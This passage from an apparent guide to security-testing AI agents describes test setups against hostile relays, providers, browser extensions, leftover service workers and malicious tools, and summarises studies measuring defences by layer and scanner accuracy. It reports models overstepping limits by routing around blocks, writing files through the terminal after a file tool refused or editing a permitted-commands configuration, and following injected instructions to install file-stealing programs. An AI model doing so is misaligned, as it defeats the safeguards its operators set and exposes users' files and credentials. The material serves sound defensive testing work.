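The stub's tool calls should come from the list of actions forbidden to the agent, such as reading a key outside the project or refunding $5,000 to a stranger. Some borderline calls should be included too. A $180 refund for a $40 kettle tests whether the gate checks refunds against the order or only against a fixed limit, and a path that leads out of the project through a link tests whether the gate resolves paths before checking them. A call to a tool that the request has disabled would reproduce what four of the 20 relays did.

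The effect of the call also depends on its timing, so Fu and colleagues insert it at a randomly chosen turn. A call that arrives while the agent is planning can redirect all its later work, while a late one may affect only a single file.

If the agent uses sign-c, the same stub can simulate either a relay or a provider. As a relay, it has no signing key, so the shim should reject its calls. To simulate a provider, the tester gives it a test provider's key. The shim should then accept its calls, and the policy gate has to stop them.

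#### The extension without permissions

This test needs two versions of the extension. The first has no access to any website and sends the agent a message under its own name. The second lists no permissions but runs a content script on the site the agent takes tasks from, which was all LayerX needed for ClaudeBleed. The tester should run both in every approval mode, since some attacks on Claude in Chrome worked only when the user had turned approvals off.

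The result should be judged from the mail server's log, which shows whether the agent went ahead. The side panel can open while the agent is still waiting for approval, as it did after Manifold's scripted click. In the honest run, the click should come from a person or a tool that controls the browser from outside, because a click generated by a script in the page is the attack being tested.

#### The site with a leftover service worker

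The tester sets up an expense site and a webmail site on different origins. The agent visits the expense site while that site is hostile, and the page installs a service worker. The tester then repairs the server, deletes the worker's script and sends the agent back with a new expense claim.

The tester can check the repaired server's log to see whether the old service worker answered the request. If the agent displays the expense form but the server has no record of sending it, the form came from the worker. The confirmation page isn't reliable evidence because the worker can forge it.

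The tester should record separately whether the old worker still answered and whether the agent then followed the worker's instruction to fetch bank statements.

#### The number of runs

A policy gate that applies a fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so each case needs only one run. Tests whose results depend on the model need many more. If an agent ignores a compromised service worker's instruction in all 20 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

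### Which layer stopped the attack

An agent can pass a test for a reason that won't hold against another attacker. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) separates cases where the model refused from cases where the agent's software blocked the action. In the tests, another agent sent the target a task that looked legitimate but led it to install a program that would let the attacker steal files from the machine. The 900 runs covered three agents (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code), five models and three versions of the attack, with 20 runs of each combination. A gateway recorded all traffic between agent and model.

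| Outcome | What decided it | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | Model | 50.1% |
| The model began the attack, then stopped | Model | 13.8% |
| The model carried out the attack, but the agent blocked it | Agent software | 9.1% |
| The attacker got the files | Neither | 27.0% |

Only 27% of the attacks succeeded, but most of the protection came from the model and would disappear if the provider were hostile. The agent's software blocked 25% of the attacks that the model carried out in full (82 of 325 runs). This is a better indication of how these agents would cope with a hostile provider, though only a rough one, because some models and attacks contributed far more of the 325 runs than others.

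The model's behaviour alone can mislead in both directions. With one version of the attack, Kimi K2.7 Code complied at least partly in all 20 runs on OpenClaw, yet the attacker never got the files. When the same model and attack were run on Claude Code, the attacker got them every time. A reviewer who read only the model's answers would have rated the two agents equally unsafe.

A "blocked" log entry doesn't prove that the action was prevented, either. When Hermes's file tool blocked a write outside its permitted folder, the model often wrote the file through the terminal instead. OpenClaw's list of permitted commands stopped some calls, but the model then edited the configuration file directly. The harness therefore has to continue the run after the first blocked action and check the decoy files and accounts at the end.

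Han traced much of Hermes's advantage to a label that warns the model when a message comes from an untrusted agent. When he replaced the label with neutral wording for one combination that had refused every attack, 60% of the attacks succeeded. Such a label is easy to add and appears to be a strong defence against prompt injection, but it does not protect against a hostile provider.

Another agent, Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, judged the outcomes in Han's study. It classified each run twice. The two classifications matched in 806 of 900 cases, which is good agreement for long and complicated records, and people settled the other 94. But testers can use a server log to check whether a particular file left the machine, without relying on a model's judgement. A log is also more complete, since Han's gateway could observe only the traffic between agent and model and would have no direct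 record of an action the agent took without calling the model.

### Scanning a tool and running it

Scanners that read code before it runs have a similar problem. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used coding models to write malicious agent tools covering 13 kinds of harm, such as stealing credentials and deleting or encrypting files. They accepted a tool only after running it in a controlled environment and observing the harm. For file theft, for example, a test server had to receive the exact contents of a planted file.

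This check mattered because many tools meant to be malicious didn't work. Without it, only 2% of the tools that the model Phi-4 generated to take over a computer's processor did so reliably. A harness that used untested tools would credit the agent with stopping attacks that could never have succeeded, which is another reason for the third run.

Hu and colleagues then gave six scanners 1,300 malicious tools, 5,727 real tools with malicious code added, and 1,147 repositories of real tools that were presumably harmless. VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs, missed nearly all the malicious tools. When the researchers counted a tool as malicious if any scanner flagged it, they caught about 89% of the malicious tools but also flagged about 66% of the harmless repositories.

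The paper reports an accuracy of 81.4% for this combined scanner, the highest of any it tested. But 86% of the samples were malicious, so a scanner that labeled every sample malicious would have been more accurate. In a real marketplace, where most tools are harmless, a company that relied on the combined scanner would spend most of its investigation time on false alarms.

Scanners also do worst on harmful behavior that looks like ordinary work. The combined scanner missed 76% of the standalone tools that encrypted files and 85% of those that took over a graphics processor, since many legitimate programs also do these things. A person or coding agent reading the source may do better when the code is short, as in the audit pilot for AEGIS, but few people will read the code of every tool they install.

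Running a tool is better evidence than scanning it, but it doesn't prove the tool is safe. Hu and colleagues inserted their code where it would run every time the agent called the tool, so a single run was enough to expose it. A tool that waited for a certain date or kind of project would pass the same test, as would a relay with a trigger. The tester can instead put her own tool in the sandbox and have it try to read the decoy key and send it out on every call. If the sandbox and the limits on outbound connections stop that tool, they should also stop a real one that attacks in the same way months later, provided nobody has loosened them since.
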